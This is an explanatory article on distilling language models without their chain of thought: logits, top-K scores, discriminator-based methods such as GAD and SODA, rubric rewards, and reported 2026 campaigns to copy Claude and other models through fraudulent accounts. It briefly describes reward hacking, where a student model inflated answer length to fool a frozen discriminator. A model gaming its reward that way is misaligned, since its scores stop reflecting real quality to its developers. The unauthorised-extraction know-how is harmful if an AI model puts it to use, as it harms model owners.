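# Distilling AI Models Without Their Chain of Thought: Answers, Probabilities and Hidden States

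## Teachers, students and the levels of access

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, and companies routinely distil their own large models into versions that fit on a phone or a laptop. Adversarial distillation is distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner. The people doing it typically have no access beyond an account with a commercial service, so they send in prompts, collect the outputs and train a student on them.

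The best-known thing to collect from a large language model is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Many providers hide it, but a student can still be trained on the teacher's answers or on its verdicts on other answers. Some services also return the probabilities behind each word, and others return a vector that represents a whole text. Anyone who has the model's files can read every number it computes. These signals come from different points in the teacher's computation, so that computation is the place to begin.

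### From hidden state to token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of V entries. To choose the next token, the model first turns every token of the text so far into a vector, a list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector with information from earlier in the text. The vector that a layer computes for a token is a hidden state. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a Google DeepMind model family with downloadable weights, has 42 layers, hidden states of 3,584 numbers and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens (Gemma Team, *Gemma 2*, 2024).

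After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state h by one large matrix W, the output layer, which has V rows and d columns. The product is a list of raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These are the logits:

z = W h

In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 this matrix alone holds about 918 million numbers, a tenth of the model. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, so that every probability is positive and they add up to one:

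pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The last step at each position is to pick a token. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026), a study of how much training data leaks from commercial services, summarises the usual procedure. The service divides the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. It then keeps some of the most likely tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one and draws a token at random. If it keeps only one token, the model always writes the most likely one. The service adds the new token to the text and repeats the computation for the next position.

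The user of a chat service sees only the final result of this computation, one token out of 256,128. The service discards the scores for the other 256,127.

### What the discarded scores teach

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens and the text so far were "The cat slept on the". A teacher might produce these numbers:

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Target if only the text is visible |
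|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 4 | 66.4% | 49.4% | 100% |
| bed | 3 | 24.4% | 30.0% | 0% |
| roof | 2 | 9.0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| tractor | −2 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0% |

Say the teacher writes "sofa". A student that trains on the text learns that "sofa" was right and that everything else was equally wrong. Now take two students that both give "sofa" 66.4%. The first agrees with the teacher about the other three tokens as well. The second has "bed" and "tractor" the wrong way round, and so puts a cat on a tractor a quarter of the time. Training on the chosen token cannot separate them, because the loss is −log 0.664, or 0.41, for both. Training on the full distribution can. The usual measure of the gap is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q:

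KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero for the first student and 1.21 for the second.

A text-only student could in principle estimate the teacher's probabilities by sampling the next word many times, since the word frequencies approach those probabilities. But "tractor" appears only about once in 600 draws, so this would take many samples even for one position in one sentence with a vocabulary of four words.

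For a language model, the distillation loss is the average of this divergence over all N positions in a text. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), which distils language models for single tasks, writes it in this form, with teacher and student both at temperature T:

L = (1/N) Σₖ KL(pₖ ‖ qₖ)

At T = 1 the score for "tractor" hardly affects the loss, but raising the temperature to T = 2 makes its probability about fifteen times larger. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed this use of temperature with handwritten digits in mind. A teacher might give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and the reverse for another 2. A student can learn from this which 2s look like 3s, but only if the probabilities are large enough to affect the loss.

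Their paper also derives the effect of a high temperature on training. If v are the teacher's logits and z the student's, the gradient of the loss for token i, which determines how training changes the student's logit, is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. When T is large compared with the logits, and each model's logits average zero, this is approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(V T²), so training pushes the student to match the teacher's logits. At lower temperatures, the very negative logits have less influence. These may be noise or may be useful, so the best temperature has to be found by experiment. In the paper's experiments, a student much too small for the task does best at intermediate temperatures.

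The T² in the denominator is a nuisance when the correct answer is also available and the student should learn from both. Hinton and his co-authors therefore multiply the distillation term by T² to keep the two in proportion:

loss = α T² KL(p ‖ q) + (1 − α)(−log q_correct)

The second term uses the student's probabilities at temperature 1. They got their best results when they gave it considerably less weight than the first. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of whether hidden triggers pass from teacher to student, uses a temperature of 2 and weights the two terms equally.

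The sum over i only makes sense if entry i is the same token in both models. That study's teacher and student both came from the Gemma 3 family, but the teacher had 262,208 output slots and the student had 262,144, so the study dropped the 64 extra slots and rescaled the rest. The problem is much harder for an outsider whose student has a different vocabulary, though plain text can be used with any student.

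### The speech experiment of 2015

In 2006, Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed that a single small model could learn what a large collection of models had learned. Hinton and colleagues credit them for this in their 2015 paper, which named the method distillation, introduced its temperature setting, and measured how much soft targets (the teacher's full probabilities) help compared with hard targets (the correct label alone).

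The test used a speech recogniser, a slightly outdated version of the one behind Android voice search. It had about 85 million parameters and assigned each short slice of audio to one of 14,000 classes. Trained on the full set of about 2,000 hours of audio, the ordinary model classified 58.9% of slices correctly. Averaging the predictions of ten such models raised this to 61.1%, and a single model distilled from the ten reached 60.8%. The word error rate, which is what a user would notice, fell only from 10.9% to 10.7%, both for the ten models and for the distilled one.

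With 3% of the data, a new model trained on hard targets needed early stopping because its accuracy dropped sharply after peaking at 44.5%. The same model trained on soft targets settled at 57.0% without early stopping. The comparison is uneven because the soft targets came from a model trained on all of the data, so the student benefited indirectly from the other 97%. This attracts unauthorised distillers because the teacher's probabilities give them much of the benefit of data and training that somebody else paid for.

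A smaller experiment in the same paper supports this point. It distilled a digit classifier into a student whose training images included no 3s. Raising a single number in the student, its overall tendency to answer "3", let it recognise 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The student's only information about 3s came from the small probabilities the teacher gave that certain 2s, 5s and 8s might be 3s. This shows that a student can learn things that no example in its training set displays, although handwritten digits are an easy problem by today's standards and nobody should expect a missing skill to transfer so cleanly from a language model.

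### Google's Gemma models

Google DeepMind has documented an authorised use at much larger scale. The 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 learned from a larger teacher's probabilities during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The team also trained a 2-billion-parameter model twice on 500 billion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The ordinary model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks and the distilled one 67.7. Both runs used the same amount of text, but distillation took more computing because the teacher also had to process every token. The extra computing may be worthwhile for a company that already owns the teacher.

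*Gemma 2* describes two further kinds of distillation, both used after pre-training. In sequence-level distillation, the models trained on answers that a larger model had mostly written, without using its probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the models wrote their own answers and received the teacher's feedback on them, which has the advantage of correcting mistakes the student actually makes.

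All sizes of Gemma 3 learned by distillation, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), but the team used only part of the teacher's distribution. For each position, it drew 256 tokens at random, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, then set all other probabilities to zero and rescaled those of the sampled tokens. The sample is about 0.1% of the 262,000-token vocabulary, which is apparently enough. A commercial service that returns only the 20 highest scores is more limited, because its list never includes the unlikely tokens that a random draw sometimes reaches, and this limit matters in experiments.

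In the same report, the smaller teacher produced better students on short training runs, while the larger teacher did so on long ones. If this holds outside pre-training, someone who can make only a modest number of queries has less reason to target the strongest model on the market.

The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's pre-training only as similar to Gemma 3's and never mentions distillation by name. Gemma 4's training probably still includes distillation.

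### What an outsider can see

Google's own engineers can read any number in the teacher. A customer sees only what the interface returns, which differs even between models from one company. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option to return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, each with its log-probability (the logarithm of its probability). The page also describes an option for the caller to add a bias to the logit of any chosen token before the model samples.

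The list of scores is not available for OpenAI's strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to remove the option to request it unless a model's reasoning effort is "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page for that model, lists efforts from "low" to "max" and text as the only output. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have the "none" setting, which implies that they can return scores, though the reference page warns that support for options differs between models. These pages go out of date quickly. The example model in the reference is already GPT-6.2 Astra, which has no entry in *Using GPT-6*.

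Under this rule, a caller can get an answer that the model reasoned about or an answer with probabilities, but not both. Any probabilities returned therefore describe how the model answers without reasoning, which is presumably not the behaviour that someone distilling the model most wants to copy.

Liu and colleagues compared other providers in the spring of 2026. They found up to 20 scores for Google's Gemini, up to five for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and none for Anthropic's Claude or for GPT-5. Their list omits version numbers for Gemini and Claude, so it is weaker evidence about the newest models than OpenAI's own pages are.

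| Level of access | What the caller sees | Where it exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The tokens of the answer | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude |
| Text plus top-K scores | The answer, and the K most likely tokens at each position with their log-probabilities | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off (K up to 20); Gemini (up to 20); OpenAI models on Azure (up to 5) |
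| Full logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary at each position | None of the hosted services above; any open-weight model on the user's own hardware |
| Embeddings | One vector for a whole text, and no generated words | Separate services for searching and comparing texts |
| Weights | Every parameter, hidden state and logit | Gemma 4, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro |

Embeddings can't be ranked above or below a list of scores in this table, because they give the caller a compressed description of the input and nothing about the next token. The other four rows are in order of increasing access, and the bottom row includes everything above it. Gemma 4, for instance, is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, modify and build on it, and whoever runs it gets its full logits. Distilling from logits takes no special skill. The documentation of Tunix,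 a software library for training language models, includes a notebook that distils the first-generation Gemma 7B into Gemma 2B by matching logits.

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, tested how much each level of access reveals in several open models that read images. The researchers showed a model a picture and asked whether it contained a certain object, requiring a one-word answer. They then trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the picture from what the model had computed. From the hidden states, the classifiers could recover almost everything about the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of background objects that no question had mentioned. The two logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly revealed things that could change the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. With more logits, the classifiers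 could also identify the material and size of the object in question and, to some extent, what else was in the scene.

The word "Yes" contains none of that information. Reading a fact off a list of logits is different from teaching a student to see, but the experiment shows that an interface with scores returns more than the provider may have meant to share.

### The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy

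The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, classifies distillation methods differently. Its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) sorts them mainly by their relation to the chain of thought. Three of its five methods target written reasoning. In exfiltration, the actor gets the teacher to write out its reasoning. In critiquing, the teacher corrects reasoning that the actor supplies. In autograding, the teacher grades an answer and explains how it reached the grade.

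The other two methods need no chain of thought. The Forum's "synthetic data generation" is ordinary sequence-level distillation, in which the actor collects the teacher's answers to well-chosen prompts and fine-tunes a student on the prompt-answer pairs. In the last method, "prompt generation for reinforcement learning", the teacher and student answer the same prompts, and a third model, the discriminator, learns to tell their answers apart. The student then trains to produce answers that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the teacher's.

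The five do not include top-K scores, full logits, embeddings or a mark without an explanation, although a student can learn from such a mark too. The brief places training on the teacher's hidden states (its inner activations) under authorised distillation, which it defines as distillation inside a company or under a permissive open-source licence. According to the brief, adversarial distillers often have only the teacher's outputs.

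This is a fair description of the usual case, but it conflates having the weights with having permission to distil the model. A licence can allow downloading but forbid distillation, and weights can be stolen. In either case, someone without permission can train a student to imitate the teacher's hidden states layer by layer.

The brief also notes that each of its five methods has innocent uses, which makes misuse hard to detect. Developers routinely use one model to grade another, for example. So "adversarial" in "adversarial distillation" describes the actor, and nothing in the training itself would show that the actor is adversarial.

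"Adversarial" has two other meanings in the same literature. The Frontier Model Forum itself calls the discriminator method an "adversarial training process", where the adversaries are two models and one is trained to detect the other's outputs. A company can use this method with its own teacher and student, without needing anyone else's permission. The word also describes inputs altered to cause errors, such as images changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposes training a network on soft labels at high temperature to make it more resistant to such alterations. In that paper the network's owner does the distilling, and the adversary is whoever tampers with the input.

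## Text only: training against a discriminator on GPT-5-Chat's answers

In November 2025, Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, which presents a worked-out version of the discriminator method on the Frontier Model Forum's list. They call it Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, a closed OpenAI model, and they used only its answers. GAD is meant to fix a weakness in sequence-level distillation, the simpler method that most people use.

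### Copying the teacher's answers

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, devised the simpler method for machine translation. They trained a large model, had it translate every sentence in the training set, and trained a small model on those translations. Ideally the small model would learn the large model's probability for every possible translation, but there are too many, so they used only the most probable one that a search could find for each sentence. This improved English-German translation by up to 4 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, according to *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019).

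With a chatbot as the teacher, this is the Forum's synthetic data generation. For each prompt x and teacher's answer y, the student trains to lower

L = −log q(y | x)

where q(y | x) is the probability the student gives to the whole answer.

During this training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text. In use, it has to continue its own text, mistakes included, which it was never trained to do. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the student sees only good answers, so it gets no signal about which of its own habits to drop. A teacher with visible probabilities could score the student's text token by token, but GPT-5-Chat returned only text.

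### The 2023 dispute over style and ability

People have argued for years about whether training on a model's answers transfers its ability or only its style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of public ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of them as equal or better. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the same models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. One answer to a question about reinforcement learning had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but was completely wrong.

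A narrower experiment in the same paper went much better. The team had ChatGPT generate 6,000 question-and-answer pairs about the kind of facts found on Wikipedia, and a student trained on them quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. So imitation transferred ability on one kind of task when the data covered it thoroughly, while broad imitation mostly transferred style. GPT-4, used as a judge, overrated the broad imitation models about as much as the crowd workers did. GAD's main results may have the same problem, since they rely on GPT-4o as the judge.

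### How the discriminator trains the student

GAD adds a second model, the discriminator D, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. It starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that turns the last token's final hidden state into the score. The discriminator trains to score the teacher's answers above the student's, while the student G trains to raise its own score. One formula covers both:

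max over G, min over D of E[ −log σ( D(y) − D(G(x)) ) ]

Here y is the teacher's answer to prompt x, G(x) is the student's, E is the average over prompts, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. This is the loss of the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by pairwise comparison. The model computes the probability that the teacher's answer wins by applying σ to the teacher's score minus the student's. If the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the student's answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. The discriminator is trained to lower the loss and the student to raise it.

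The student picks its tokens by sampling, and gradients can't pass through that step, so GAD treats the discriminator's score as a reward and uses reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the student writes eight answers. The algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the spread, and makes the above-average answers more likely. Because answers are scored only relative to their group, the best of eight poor answers still gets a positive signal.

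Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a follow-up from Meta AI, work out what an ideal discriminator would learn:

D\*(x, y) = log( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ) + c(x)

where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole answer, and c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Suppose the teacher gives answers of type A 80% of the time and type B 20%, and the student does the opposite. The ideal scores for A and B then differ by log 16, or 2.77. In other words, a perfect discriminator would recover from text alone how much likelier the teacher is than the student to give a certain answer, even though the service never returns a probability. A real discriminator, trained on one teacher answer per prompt, only approximates this.

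Averaged over the student's own answers, the log-ratio in the formula is −KL(q ‖ p), so raising the reward lowers the KL divergence in the reverse direction from ordinary distillation. This reverse divergence heavily penalises answers the teacher would never give, but penalises only lightly the omission of some of the teacher's answers. Chi and colleagues show the effect with a toy teacher whose outputs, the numbers 0 to 9, cluster around several values, and a student that can form only one cluster. Sequence-level distillation spreads the student's outputs across all the numbers, including ones the teacher rarely picks, while GAD concentrates them on a cluster the student can reproduce.

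The student and discriminator need to start out roughly matched. For the first of three passes over the data, the student trains on the teacher's answers in the ordinary way while the discriminator trains on the same data. In tests with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, skipping this warm-up for the student lowered the final score by 1.1 points. Skipping it for the discriminator lowered the score by 1.8 points, which left the student slightly below plain sequence-level distillation. Using a discriminator larger than the student didn't help.

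### Results on chat

Chi and colleagues took 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and obtained GPT-5-Chat's answer to each. The five students were models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families that could already follow instructions. To grade them, GPT-4o answered each of 500 held-out prompts, then marked its own answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's mark divided by the sum of the two marks, times 100, so 50 means the student matched GPT-4o. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 on the same scale.

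| Student | Before | Sequence-level distillation | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The scale compresses differences between marks. If GPT-4o's answer gets an 8, a score of 50.0 corresponds to a mark of 8.0 for the student, 50.6 to 8.2, 51.7 to 8.6 and 52.1 to 8.7.

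GAD beat sequence-level distillation for every student, and also on three sets of prompts from other sources. On those three sets, sequence-level distillation often left the students' scores unchanged or lowered them. On Dolly, one of these sets, it lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4. Human annotators compared three of the GAD students with the same models before distillation and after sequence-level distillation. In almost every comparison, the GAD student won more than half of the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

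The sequence-level student shared more short phrases with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD student did, but scored lower. The paper's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning memorises local wording, while GAD captures the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics". An explanation based on style is slightly awkward given the 2023 results.

### Did the student match its teacher?

The paper's main claim is that Qwen2.5-14B became comparable to GPT-5-Chat, and on the scores above it did, with 52.1 to the teacher's 51.7. But these scores cannot show that distillation closed the gap in ability between the two models, because they were nearly level before it. The undistilled student was only 1.7 points behind on the scores above, and on the other three sets it averaged 49.5 against the teacher's 49.8. On Vicuna, a set of 80 questions, it scored 50.0 and the teacher 49.9.

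It's also odd that the GAD student beat the teacher on all four sets, because GAD only trains a student to be indistinguishable from its teacher. Length may be part of the reason. On the LMSYS prompts, the student's answers averaged 322 tokens before distillation and 439 after GAD, against 329 for the teacher. GPT-4o is instructed to consider the level of detail when grading, which probably favours longer answers. Chi and colleagues say that GAD preserves the student's original answer lengths, which is roughly true on Vicuna (475 tokens before, 500 after) but not on LMSYS. They also chose each run's checkpoint by its GPT-4o score, among those with acceptable answer lengths, so the final score is somewhat inflated.

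No human annotator compared the student with GPT-5-Chat, so the parity claim rests only on GPT-4o's evaluation. When Ma and colleagues trained the 7B student with GAD themselves, the discriminator picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average during the adversarial phase, compared with the 50% expected if the student's answers were indistinguishable from the teacher's.

The comparison with sequence-level distillation still holds, because both students started from the same model and were scored by the same judge. GAD seems to be the better way to learn GPT-5-Chat's manner of answering. The paper reports no results on mathematics or code, where answers can be checked.

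### Why the discriminator has to keep learning

In most reinforcement learning from preferences, the model that assigns rewards is trained once and then frozen. Chi and colleagues tried this with their discriminator. After warming up a student, they kept it frozen while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student's answers had grown to as many as 1,300 tokens and no longer resembled the teacher's. This is an example of reward hacking, since the student had found a way to raise its score without improving its answers.

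A frozen discriminator has been trained to distinguish the teacher from only one version of the student. If its training data included no 1,300-token student answers, it didn't learn to give such answers low scores. GAD adds the student's new long answers to the discriminator's next batch as examples of what the teacher doesn't write. Chi and colleagues saw no reward hacking in GAD over the whole run of about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up.

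A discriminator trained only on the student's latest answers can forget mistakes that the student has temporarily stopped making. Ma and colleagues therefore fill half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from roughly the previous 16 steps. In the earlier example, the student currently gives answer A 20% of the time. If it recently gave A 50% of the time, mixing current and recent answers equally shrinks the ideal score gap between A and B from 2.77 to 2.01, so one unusual batch has less effect on the reward.

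They tested this on two students with three judges, none of them GPT-4o, and beat GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. The average gains were between 1.0 and 2.0 points. They also re-ran GAD, and its advantage over sequence-level distillation looks real, but the size depends a lot on the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B on LMSYS, GAD's lead was 1.6 points in the original paper but 0.2 (49.1 against 48.9) in their re-run with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Averaged over all four prompt sets, the lead ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points across judges for this student, and from 1.1 to 2.4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

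Chen and colleagues do away with the discriminator. Their method, SODA, records one answer per prompt from the untrained student and never updates that record. After a warm-up on the teacher's answers, the student trains on pairs, with the teacher's answer y⁺ as the better one and its own old answer y⁻ as the worse:

L = −log σ( β log[q(y⁺ | x) / q_w(y⁺ | x)] − β log[q(y⁻ | x) / q_w(y⁻ | x)] )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but the discriminator's score is replaced by a constant β times the log of a ratio: the probability the student now gives an answer, divided by the probability its warmed-up copy q_w gave it. This method is called direct preference optimisation and is commonly used to train chatbots on human preferences. On eight H100 chips, training Qwen2.5-7B this way took about 4 hours, compared with about 40 for GAD.

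SODA matched or beat GAD's scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. But Chen and colleagues copied the GAD scores from the original paper and evaluated their own students slightly differently. Their students always chose the most likely token, whereas GAD's sampled at temperature 0.8, and GPT-4o graded each pair of answers in both orders. These differences could easily account for the 0.9 points. The results also omit Qwen2.5-14B, the student behind the parity claim. The evidence for SODA's time saving is therefore stronger than the evidence for its higher scores.

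The old answers have to be the student's own. Qwen2.5-3B's score dropped from 49.2 to 48.0 when Chen and colleagues substituted answers from a different model family, and to 47.7 when they used deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini. Fresh answers collected partway through training also made the result worse, whereas in the frozen-discriminator test the problem was out-of-date feedback. The difference is probably that the SODA student writes no new text while it trains, so it can't drift into 1,300-token answers that exploit a faulty score. Chen and colleagues suggest that fresh answers do worse because they are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. For the same reason, they don't expect SODA to work on students of around 72 billion parameters or more.

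### A test on mathematics

All of these scores come from judges rating chat answers, a kind of test on which the imitation models of 2023 also did well. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GAD on competition mathematics, with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B, with its separate thinking phase switched off, as the student. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, GAD raised the student's score from 24.2% to 27.5%, compared with the teacher's 80.8%.

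They suggest this is because a weak student's solutions are too easy to recognise. A discriminator that can easily pick out the teacher's solution learns little about which of eight student attempts is closest to correct. Zhu and Wang (2026) had a similar problem in *TAD* when they applied the idea to a robot arm. Their first discriminator was right almost 99.8% of the time, and the arm didn't improve.

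Hong and colleagues replace the discriminator with explicit criteria. For each problem, the teacher compares four of its own solutions with eight of the student's and writes 4 to 12 weighted yes-or-no criteria. It then checks every student solution against them without being told who wrote it, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the solution meets. In one example, the problem had no solution because an expression that is always odd can't be a multiple of 2024. A student attempt with an invented derivation scored 0.23 because it met one criterion, stating a final answer. A partly correct attempt scored 0.77. When the teacher instead gave each attempt an overall mark, the scores were closer, at 0.55 and 0.70.

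The student scored 65.0% on the examination with this reward. It scored 62.5% when the teacher gave only overall marks, so most of the gain comes from having the teacher mark the answers. With an open 30-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored 63.3% when trained with the criteria and 47.9% when trained on the teacher's probabilities.

So text feedback can raise a score that doesn't depend on style, which broad imitation failed to do in 2023. But much of the 41-point gain may come from the student learning to do in its answer what it could already do in its thinking, rather than gaining new ability. With its thinking phase switched on, Qwen3-4B scored 70.4% on the same examination before any distillation and 75.4% after training with the criteria. None of the baselines rewards the student just for reaching the right answer, so the results can't show how much of the gain needed a stronger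 teacher.

The student improved much less in science. After training on 20,000 science questions with the same kind of reward, its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, rose from 35.7% to 36.5%, while the teacher scores 78.7%. A lack of knowledge can't be the whole reason, because the untrained student scores 53.6% with its thinking phase switched on. So far, the strong evidence that text alone transfers ability comes from training students for mathematics and testing them on it. That fits the distinction Gudibande and colleagues drew between narrow and broad imitation better than it fits their paper's title.

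The methods also differ in how long they need the teacher. GAD, SODA and persistent negatives use a fixed set of answers. Ma and colleagues never queried GPT-5-Chat during training, because the Microsoft team had published 192,000 of its answers for anyone to download. Once such a set exists, the teacher's owner cannot see the training that uses it. Rubric-based training needs the teacher throughout, to write criteria and mark answers. In the mathematics run, the teacher marked roughly 136,000 student solutions, and the whole pipeline cost an estimated $1,500.

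## Campaigns reported in 2026: answers and judgments as training data

Hong and colleagues used their teacher as an examiner, and at least one company appears to have used a rival's model in the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic reported that some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against rubrics.

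OpenAI and Google also made accusations that month, and Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, as Lawfare reported. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies already named, and alleged that the six had taken billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. OpenAI published reports in September and November, mainly about attempts to extract hidden reasoning, but the second also describes an experiment on how much performance a student model loses without that reasoning.

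### What the companies collected

Apart from hidden reasoning, the reported material consists of answers, records of tool use, and judgments. The table combines Anthropic's account with the advisory's entries for five of the companies.

| Company | Answers | Tool use | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Writing, legal work, question answering, replies to politically sensitive questions | "Agentic functions" | Grading against rubrics |
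| Moonshot AI | Software engineering, mathematics, data analysis, computer vision | Agents that call tools or operate a computer | Possibly, under "reinforcement learning" |
| Alibaba | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation | None named | Possibly, under "RL" |
| MiniMax | Software engineering | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration | Possibly, under "RL" |
| StepFun | Coding | "Agentic functions" | None named |

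Z.AI aimed to learn chain-of-thought reasoning from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

The answers are material for ordinary sequence-level distillation. More unusually, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from such topics. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude's writing ability to teach its models a behaviour that Claude doesn't have.

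Records of tool use reveal more than answers do. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as running a program or searching the web. If a user asks it to repair some code, it might run the tests, open one file, change two lines and run the tests again. Its final answer may be a single sentence, but the record of its actions shows how it found the fault, even if the provider hides all of its reasoning. A student can train to predict each action from what came before. All the targets that Anthropic lists for MiniMax, the source of about four fifths of the exchanges, involve tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

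Judgments are the hardest training data to identify in these campaigns, and DeepSeek's rubric grading is the only explicit case. The advisory's entries for Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax mention reinforcement learning but don't specify what the companies took for it. They may have taken the teacher's grades, or tasks for the student to practise on. Anthropic notes that some distillers want tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. If those tasks have checkable answers, the student can train on them without grades from the teacher.

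No public report appears to document a student trained on log-probabilities or hidden states. Anthropic mentions neither, and neither appears in the advisory's entries for the five companies in the table. This is unsurprising for Claude, because chat services don't return hidden states and Liu and colleagues found that Claude doesn't return log-probabilities. But the advisory also lists GPT-4o, which did offer log-probabilities for its most likely tokens. OpenAI could presumably tell from its records whether anyone had requested them in bulk.

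GPT-oss-20b, one of Moonshot's alleged teachers, would have made such training easy. OpenAI released the model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can download it and read all of its logits and hidden states without an account that OpenAI could ban. The agencies don't explain what Moonshot did with the model, or why they list an openly licensed model among the teachers whose "restricted proprietary" capabilities they say Chinese companies extracted.

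### How a judgment becomes a reward

A judgment can be a mark, such as 7 out of 10, or a preference for one answer over another. The simplest way to use a mark is as the reward, in place of the score from GAD's discriminator. If the teacher gives four attempts at a problem 3, 5, 5 and 9, GRPO subtracts the group's average from each mark and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and 1.61. Training then raises the probability of every token in the fourth attempt and lowers the probability of those in the other three.

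This requires querying the teacher at every step. A distiller can instead store the teacher's judgments and train a reward model to predict them. If the judgments are preferences, the distiller can use the same Bradley-Terry loss as GAD's discriminator, but compare the answers the teacher preferred with those it rejected, instead of the teacher's answers with the student's. If the teacher prefers answer A to answer B in 80% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores A higher by log 4, or 1.39. The reward model can then score as many answers as the student can write, and the teacher's owner sees none of this scoring. The distiller can also skip the reward model and train the student on the preference pairs with direct preference optimisation.

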